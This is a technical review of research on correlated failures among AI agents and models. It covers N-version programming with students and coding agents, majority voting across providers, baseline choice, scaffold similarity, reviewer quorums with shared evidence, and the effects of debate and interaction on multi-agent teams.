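Bhardwaj and colleagues preregistered the prediction that failures would coincide most for two copies of one model, less for two models from one provider and least for models from two providers. The first difference held in all three arrangements of agents that they tested, but the second did not. In the handoff, the two measures of overlap gave opposite rankings. The odds ratio was slightly lower for the pair with different providers, by an amount that could be chance, while Jaccard overlap was higher for that pair (0.79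 against 0.74). Ministral 8B, a weak model, failed alone on 757 jobs, which lowered its pair's Jaccard overlap without making its failures any less related to its partner's. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the odds ratio for this reason, though they acknowledge choosing it after seeing the data.

The provider result comes from one model per condition, so it doesn't show whether providers matter in general. The experiment also can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger or weaker one, because no two models had both different origins and matching failure rates in every condition.

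Some of the joint failures probably came from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. When three agents worked on the same job without seeing one another's output, the failures of two copies of Mistral Small had an odds ratio of about 160 to 205, which is still high but well below the 784 in the handoff. The handoff also explains why a much stronger first agent helped so much. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed 1.7% of 1,901 jobs and the second agent, again Mistral Small, failed 5.9%. Both failed on 33 jobs (1.7%), compared with about 2 if their failures were independent, so the failures were still closely linked, but there were few of them.

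Besides their instructions, all the pairs shared an output limit of 160 tokens per call and a prompt limit of 3,200 characters. A job that needs a longer reply would fail for any model, just like the invented scaffold fault. In a test with a Meta model, 1,352 of 2,000 planned jobs returned an empty reply, possibly because the model used up its tokens on reasoning before it wrote an answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues treated these as missing data, but a company running the same pipeline would have to treat them as failures. The other models mostly did not have this problem, so a shared setting can hurt one provider's model far more than another's.

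The experiment can't show how much of the 33.1% the cap and the other settings caused, because no condition changed them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) lists shared scaffolds, prompts and tools among the possible sources of correlated errors, but it presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure how much they contribute either.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repeat

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking radar points against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work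 and accepted only versions that passed 200 random tests.

They then ran every version on the same one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and all of them succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

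The two universities are a rough counterpart to two providers, and using both added little protection. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that several versions shared appeared in versions from both universities. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one version. Knight and Leveson pointed to gaps in the students' understanding rather than to the specification, which had already been used and corrected in an earlier experiment. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero.

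Counting shared failures can miss shared mistakes, because versions with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five scaffolds and asked each to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while only 115 such inputs were predicted.

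| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Prediction if independent | about 127 | 115 |

Ron and colleagues also compared programs in pairs. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different scaffolds and each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of these pairs (55%), compared with 65% of pairs from the same scaffold. Among the other pairs from different scaffolds, phi was zero or negative in 50, and the failures partly overlapped in 21.

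The published counts include 121 pairs of programs with identical failures, but only 21 programs failed at all. The only way to get 121 such pairs from 21 programs is one group of 16 that all failed on the same inputs, plus one separate pair. The 16 programs failed on 419 inputs, which account for nearly all of the 429 joint failures. The split between same-scaffold and cross-scaffold pairs implies that the group included programs from Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini and OpenCode. Codex was the only scaffold whose accepted programs never failed.

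The main fault was a geometric shortcut. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs checked this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them, so these programs reported that some points did not fit when they did. Ron and colleagues sometimes attribute the shared failures to a difficult or ambiguous specification, but in their own analysis of the code they class this fault as an implementation error. In two other conditions, however, the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

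A shared scaffold can't explain the group of 16, because it spans four scaffolds. Provider and scaffold mostly changed together in this experiment; for example, Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models and Codex ran only OpenAI's. Most cross-scaffold pairs therefore differed in both, yet more than half of the pairs with failures to compare failed identically. Similar training, a common shortcut in geometry and the wording of the specification are more likely causes. The specification is four decades old, so the models may have seen the problem or solutions to it in training.

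Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times per million inputs, and the average group of three failed 131 times. But every group with at least two members from the 16, about a quarter of all possible groups, failed on all 419 shared inputs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, and the average for groups of three was only about a quarter lower than that.

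Acceptance tests may make the surviving programs more alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests are most likely to catch mistakes unique to one programmer, which leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off between more reliable versions and possibly less diversity among them. Agents face a similar trade-off if their scaffold makes every model run the same tests before finishing. Each model fixes the bugs that the tests reveal, so any bugs left in either model's work are ones that the tests can't detect.

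### Voting among twelve models

Models from different providers are also far from independent without an agent scaffold. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, each in a single reply. They used three kinds of prompt and took five samples of each combination. They then discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, because those failures showed that a model couldn't do the task rather than that it had made a particular mistake.

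For each pair of solutions, Nogueira and colleagues subtracted the number of shared failures expected by chance from the actual number and divided the difference by its standard deviation. If two solutions each fail 3 of 10 tests, the expected number is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the pair scores 3.0 if they share all 3 failures and 1.6 if they share 2.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Nearly two thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures on ordinary tests than chance predicts. Solutions from different models scored 0.36 lower on average than solutions from the same model, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03. Earlier experiments showed that a prompt's wording can change how a reply looks, but in this study it made almost no difference to which tests a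 solution failed.

The choice of models mattered more. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.80 together, close to independence, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 averaged 2.40. The strongest models tended to have the most distinctive failures. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to pick the same wrong answer. The two studies measure different things, since Nogueira and colleagues compare which tests a program fails, and two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs.

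To measure the practical effect, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority voting and counted a problem as solved only if the majority passed every test. The average solution was correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised that to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, which implies an accuracy of about 95% for independent solutions.

| Solutions that vote | Share of possible gain, three votes | Share of possible gain, five votes |
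|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore recovers almost twice as much of the gain expected from independent runs as resampling one model does, but still less than half of it. In votes among five, mixed groups solved 91% of problems and single-model groups solved 94%, probably because strong models had more solutions left after the filtering and so formed more of the single-model groups. A team that replaces two runs of its best model with two weaker models may gain variety but lose accuracy.

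These percentages may not carry over to agents. Several of the models were small or old, and the solutions were short programs rather than long agent runs. An agent can also test its code and correct mistakes before any vote.

### Why the baseline changes the verdict

All of these studies compare joint failures with a prediction that depends on what they count as ordinary agreement. Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, and Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted joint failures from overall failure rates. This treats every input as equally hard, so any variation in difficulty shows up as dependence. Nogueira and colleagues make the same assumption within each set of tests, but they analyze ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce its effect.

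Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this choice matters. They reanalyzed the two sets of multiple-choice answers that Kim and colleagues had analyzed, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. When the prediction ignored difficulty, the models agreed far more than expected. Including difficulty removed most of the excess agreement on both leaderboards and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

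The result also depends on which models are used to estimate difficulty. Jo and colleagues first estimated difficulty using only OpenAI's models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and the models' errors looked almost uncorrelated. As they added other providers' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. If every model in the sample makes the same mistake, the calculation rates the question as hard and doesn't count the shared mistake as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues point out that excess agreement is therefore hardest to measure when the models are alike.

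They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, for example, the two versions fail independently once the difficulty of each input is known, so difficulty accounts for all the correlation between their failures.

Suppose that 10% of tasks in the invented scaffold are hard in any scaffold and another 10% trigger this scaffold's fault. Models fail each of these tasks with probability 0.9 and each of the remaining 80% with probability 0.1. Two models in the scaffold then each fail 26% of tasks, and both fail on 17%.

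| Baseline | Predicted joint failures | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rates only | 6.8% | 10.2 points |
| Difficulty estimated in other scaffolds | 11.3% | 5.7 points |
| Difficulty estimated in the same scaffold | 17.0% | 0 points |

The first baseline counts naturally hard tasks as evidence of dependence. The last counts the scaffold's fault as part of task difficulty, which hides the fault even though it causes nearly half of the joint failures. Only the baseline in the middle row isolates the scaffold's effect. It allows for tasks that are hard everywhere and spreads the remaining failures evenly over the other tasks. It then attributes to this scaffold any joint failures beyond the number that this predicts.

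The same uncertainty applies to the 33.1% joint failure rate for different providers. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their jobs from six types. If two models failed every job of the same two types and passed all the others, they would fail together on 33% of jobs, while their overall failure rates would predict 11% if their failures were independent. This gap could occur even if the shared scaffold had no effect.

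Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline based on a theory of what the comparison should explain, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. A team deciding whether to pay for a second provider can avoid most of this problem by running both agents on its own kind of task and comparing how often both fail with how often the better agent fails twice when rerun. The cause of the shared failures doesn't affect that decision, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to repair the scaffold.

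## Other ways to make agents' failures less alike

Adding a second provider's model changes only one of the things that two agents share. They still run in the same scaffold, usually receive the same information, and often see each other's output. A team can vary these too, or it can choose models by how often they fail together rather than by which company trained them.

### Running the agents in different scaffolds

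A second scaffold removes the joint failures that the first scaffold's faults cause. In the invented example with model gaps and scaffold faults, it helped as much as a second provider did. That example assumed the two scaffolds had faults on different tasks, but real scaffolds can be similar even when their names differ.

Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the source code of three open scaffolds that began with very different designs. LangChain's deepagents had built-in planning, subagents and memory. Pi had four tools and a base prompt of about 300 tokens. In DeepSeek's dsh (the DeepSeek Harness in the score tables above), every part was a replaceable plug-in, including the main loop.

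Since then, deepagents and Pi have moved toward each other. The developers of deepagents dropped its standard prompt and took the planning list out of the default setup. Pi's developers had rejected subagents and history compression, but Pi now has two versions of compression, and its session format reserves a place for subagents. Dai lists five features that all three scaffolds now have:

- a main loop that is small or borrowed from other software;
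- a session record that keeps old entries and adds new ones, though deepagents does this only in part;
- a stored list of each model's quirks;
- a prompt that gives only the names and short descriptions of extra instructions, which the model opens when it needs them;
- defined places where developers can swap components.

Some of this similarity comes from shared code, because dsh's general-purpose connection to model providers runs on Pi's published package. A wrong entry in that package about a model's limits could cause the same failure in both scaffolds. Dai also found that when Amazon's Bedrock service briefly limits requests, Pi can mistake the error for a full context window and replace the conversation with a summary. Whether dsh has the same fault depends on which parts of the package it uses.

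Scaffolds can also share a weakness without sharing code. To save space, deepagents replaces very long tool results with a preview of the beginning and end, and Lewis's Yuj does much the same with old results. Both can therefore hide the middle of a long log, but in deepagents the model can still open the stored result.

Dai did not test whether the three scaffolds make agents behave alike. The study covers only three cases. One analyst read the code with help from AI agents and defined the five features while reading deepagents and Pi. The scaffolds also still differ in important ways, including that dsh refuses to run commands outside a protected environment, while Pi provides no such protection.

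Rombaut similarly found that most scaffolds combine a few common kinds of loop and don't fall into separate types. *Harness Engineering* (2026) extends the comparison to eleven systems, including the providers' own scaffolds, and covers prompt content and permission rules. Before adopting a second scaffold, a team could check whether it differs from the first in the parts that have caused failures, such as time limits, output limits and test-log trimming.

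The main drawback is that the second scaffold may suit the model badly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that one τ-bench scaffold, react, was the worst of four for all three models tested. Each model scored 0.20 to 0.27 lower in react than in its best scaffold. Rerunning one combination of model and scaffold changed the score by 0.13, so noise may explain part of these differences.

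A weaker agent can still be a useful second attempt. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and a rerun solves 8 of those 20. The same model in another scaffold fails 35 of the 100 tasks, but it is a better second attempt than the rerun if it solves more than 8 of the original 20. If its failures were unrelated to the first agent's, it would fail about 7 of them and solve 13. But the team benefits only if it can tell which result is right, for example by running tests. Without a reliable check, it will sometimes replace a correct result with the weaker agent's mistake.

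### Giving agents separate information

Agents in different scaffolds can still fail together if they all read the same wrong data. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) study groups of agents whose approval is required for a risky action, such as deleting a copy of a database. They count the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers for the action to be approved. This number is 1 if two of three reviewers must approve and all three read the same monitoring data. It is also 1 if two reviewers must both approve and they query different services that draw on one database. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers without requiring more approvals never raises the number.

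They illustrated this with a simulation in which a fault corrupted one source of evidence. The reviewers were simple programs that approved or rejected actions at random with set probabilities. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the group approved.

| Three reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
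| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.11% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.06% |

The published figures imply that a simulated reviewer approves an unsafe action about 90% of the time if it reads the corrupted source and about 4% of the time if it doesn't, and these two probabilities roughly reproduce the whole table. When all three reviewers read the corrupted source, at least two approve with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97%. When only one reads it, at least one of the other two must also approve by mistake, so the probability is about 0.9 × (1 − 0.96²), or 7%.

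Because He and Yu chose these probabilities, the simulation shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often shared evidence misleads real models. It also left out faults common to one model family, so one model with three sources did as well as three models, although real copies of one model often repeat each other's mistakes. He and Yu wrote 120 tasks for a test with real models but haven't run it. In one task, a monitoring service reports no active queries on a database copy that still has three, while network records and the database's own status show the truth.

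For a software team, separating information could mean that the reviewing agent reads the original requirements and runs the tests itself instead of relying on the author's summary. This prevents the summary from passing on mistakes, but the scaffold still influences the reviewer, because a scaffold that cuts long test logs will cut the reviewer's logs too.

Giving each reviewer separate evidence is often impossible, because each source has to be enough on its own to judge the action. Requiring every reviewer to approve also blocks more safe actions. If three reviewers each wrongly rejected 4% of safe actions, and their errors were independent, about 12% of safe actions would be blocked (1 − 0.96³).

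### Keeping agents apart until they have answered

Agents that start with different ideas can lose those differences by reading each other's work. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles or finding short routes. They scored each solution with a program and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each way of working together changed the average score on eight tasks, compared with agents working independently.

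| Way of working together | Team of one model | Team of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Agents solve, review and refine | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Agents work independently, then one combines their solutions | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading complete solutions helped teams whose agents all used the same model but hurt teams that mixed models. The average distance between agents' solutions fell from 0.315 before they interacted to 0.229 afterward. Combining solutions rarely produced anything new. On five of seven tasks, the combining model copied the best solution at least 80% of the time.

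Mixed teams lose from interacting partly because they start from a stronger position, with more varied solutions to pick from when their members work independently. The benefit of mixing models is uncertain. In a separate test on three tasks, mixing raised the average score by 0.188, but by only 0.014 without the one task on which GPT-4o gave the same fairly good answer every time. None of the ways of working together beat the best single-agent method on average.

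Communication did help when an agent could easily find the mistake. In a knapsack problem, where items must fit within a weight limit, a critic can point out that the bag is overweight and suggest removing an item. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for teams of one model. Another task required agents to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced. Mistakes are hard to spot in a long list of numbers, and mixed teams produced no valid solutions in 10 runs, while teams of one model produced 6.

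*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found a similar problem in teams that organized their own discussions. The teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their strongest member, even when the researchers told them which member that was. The agents tended to compromise between their views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams compromised more. Compromising also made it harder for a malicious member to mislead the team.

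*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares agents that debate with agents that only recheck their own answers. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on math and science questions, with ten copies of one model debating for three rounds. In debate, agents adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time, and groups often voted down a correct answer that a member had given. In the worst case, a group's accuracy was 32.3 points lower than if it had always picked a correct answer when one of its members gave one. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as rechecking and was no more accurate. Each team used a single model, so the experiment does not show how mixed teams would behave.

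Bhardwaj and colleagues' agents also failed together more often when one handed its work to the next than when they worked separately. These results suggest that each agent should commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's. Ann and colleagues propose that agents then share scores or causes of failure instead of complete solutions, but they didn't test which of these works best. For a coding team, a failing test is probably the most useful thing to share, because it points to a specific fault without showing the other agent's approach.

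### Choosing models by how often they fail together

Even when agents work separately, a system still has to choose among their answers. Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, tested 23 models on three sets of hard science questions. The models never saw one another's answers. The researchers combined the answers by majority vote or with a judge model, or trained a router to pick one model for each question. Adding models nearly always lowered the system's score, though it would have raised the score if the system had always picked a correct answer when one existed.

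The researchers tried eight ways of choosing which models to include. Picking models that made different mistakes usually gave a lower score than the best model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the largest question set, the only groups that beat their best member were some of those drawn from a single model family. On the other two sets, groups chosen for accuracy and judged by a model gained up to about 2 points. The 23 models ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so a group chosen only for variety could include models too weak to help.

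Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, had more success by giving accuracy most of the weight. They chose teams of three from 11 models of similar size, each from a different developer. Provider could not guide the choice, since every team had three. Their method scores a team on three measures:

1. the average accuracy of its members;
2. how strongly their failures go together, measured by Yule's Q, which is the odds ratio minus one divided by the odds ratio plus one;
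3. how differently they spread probability over the possible answers.

Yule's Q is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when one model fails only on questions that the other also fails. The odds ratio of 46.9 in the earlier example corresponds to a Q of 0.96. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, teams chosen this way averaged 75.52% correct, compared with 74.72% for the three most accurate models. The method picked the same team as accuracy alone on four of these benchmarks, and on the other three its team scored 1.87 points higher on average. On six further benchmarks the average gain was 0.31 points. Measuring co-failure helped a little when the candidates were about equally strong.

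Teng and colleagues needed questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for warning signs in ordinary replies instead. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program. If two replies follow similar patterns, the program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. The distance between replies x and y is

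(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size. If the replies take 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 together, the distance is 80/120, or 0.67. If they take 130 together, it is 0.25. Part of this distance reflects only which characters each model uses. Tieman and Markou estimated that part by scrambling the order of the bytes in every reply, and then removed it.

On all ten benchmarks of questions with fixed answers, models with a larger remaining distance between them shared fewer wrong answers, after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar models to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted this agreement.

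This correlation is too weak to pick a team with, because it leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. It also depends on the correction for characters, since the uncorrected distance correlated slightly in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou didn't test teams, and they ran the models without a scaffold or tools. Their measure might help narrow a long list of candidates before proper testing.

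All three studies compared models outside an agent scaffold. Since the scaffold affects which tasks a model fails, a team should measure co-failure in the scaffold it plans to use. Good agents fail rarely, so the team would need many tasks to compare their failures. It would also have to repeat the measurement whenever it changes a model.

### An experiment that would rank the options

No published result compares these options directly, because each study changed something different and measured a different outcome. A direct test would run several providers' models in several scaffolds on the same tasks and count how often each pair of agents fails on the same task. The smallest useful version would have three models of similar strength from three providers and three scaffolds with little code in common, one of them minimal. Each of the nine agents would run at least twice, so that pairs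 of runs could share both model and scaffold, only the model, only the scaffold, or neither.

| Pair | Number of pairs | What its joint failures show |
|---|---|---|
| An agent and its own rerun | 9 | The baseline |
| Two providers, one scaffold | 9 | The benefit of changing the provider |
| One model, two scaffolds | 9 | The benefit of changing the scaffold |
| Two providers, two scaffolds | 18 | The benefit of changing both |

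The tasks should be hard enough that agents fail often. If a second provider cut joint failures from 17.0% to 10.6%, as in the invented example, comparing one pair of each kind on about 200 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole grid would then take 3,600 runs. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 800 tasks.

The researchers would need no extra runs to test choosing models by how rarely they fail together. They could use half of the tasks to find the pair of models that fails together least, then compare it on the other half with a random pair from different providers. Testing the effects of information and communication would need a reviewing stage. One group of reviewers would receive the author's summary and solution, another would receive separate evidence, and a third would receive the author's evidence but commit to an answer before seeing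 the author's. The researchers should also record how many tokens each option uses, because a fair comparison gives every option the same token budget.

Several studies have part of this design. *SpecPath* (2026) planned 1,470 runs with models from seven providers in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, with three repeats. But it covers only five families of tasks, and it measures whether an agent still succeeds when the specification reaches the same final requirements by a different route. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran 76 combinations four times each and compared the best of an agent's four runs with their average, which shows how much reruns can add. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, the gap was 19.4 points for a MiniMax model in OpenCode. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) made 2,160 runs per task, with five runs of each configuration, and separated differences between configurations from noise between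 reruns. Neither of the last two analyses shows whether two different agents fail on the same tasks.

Existing leaderboards can't fill the gap. Hardy and colleagues found that most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so removing one benchmark-scaffold pair can remove nearly all the evidence about that scaffold.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* comes closest, because it has seven models, three shared scaffolds and reruns. Its flips, the tasks on which two runs differ, can be converted into joint failures. Adding two agents' failure rates counts each joint failure twice and each flip once, so the joint rate is the sum of the failure rates minus the flip rate, divided by two. Suppose every agent failed 40% of the 45 hard tasks, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in OpenCode. The published median flip rates would then give these joint failure rates:

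| Change between the two runs | Flips | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% | 33.5% |
| Scaffold | 13% | 33.5% |
| Model | 26% | 27.0% |

By these figures, using a different model would remove 6.5 points of joint failures, and using a different scaffold would remove none. The estimate is rough, because the models don't all fail 40% of the tasks, and some flips occur only because one model is stronger. The published medians also don't cover pairs that differ in both model and scaffold.
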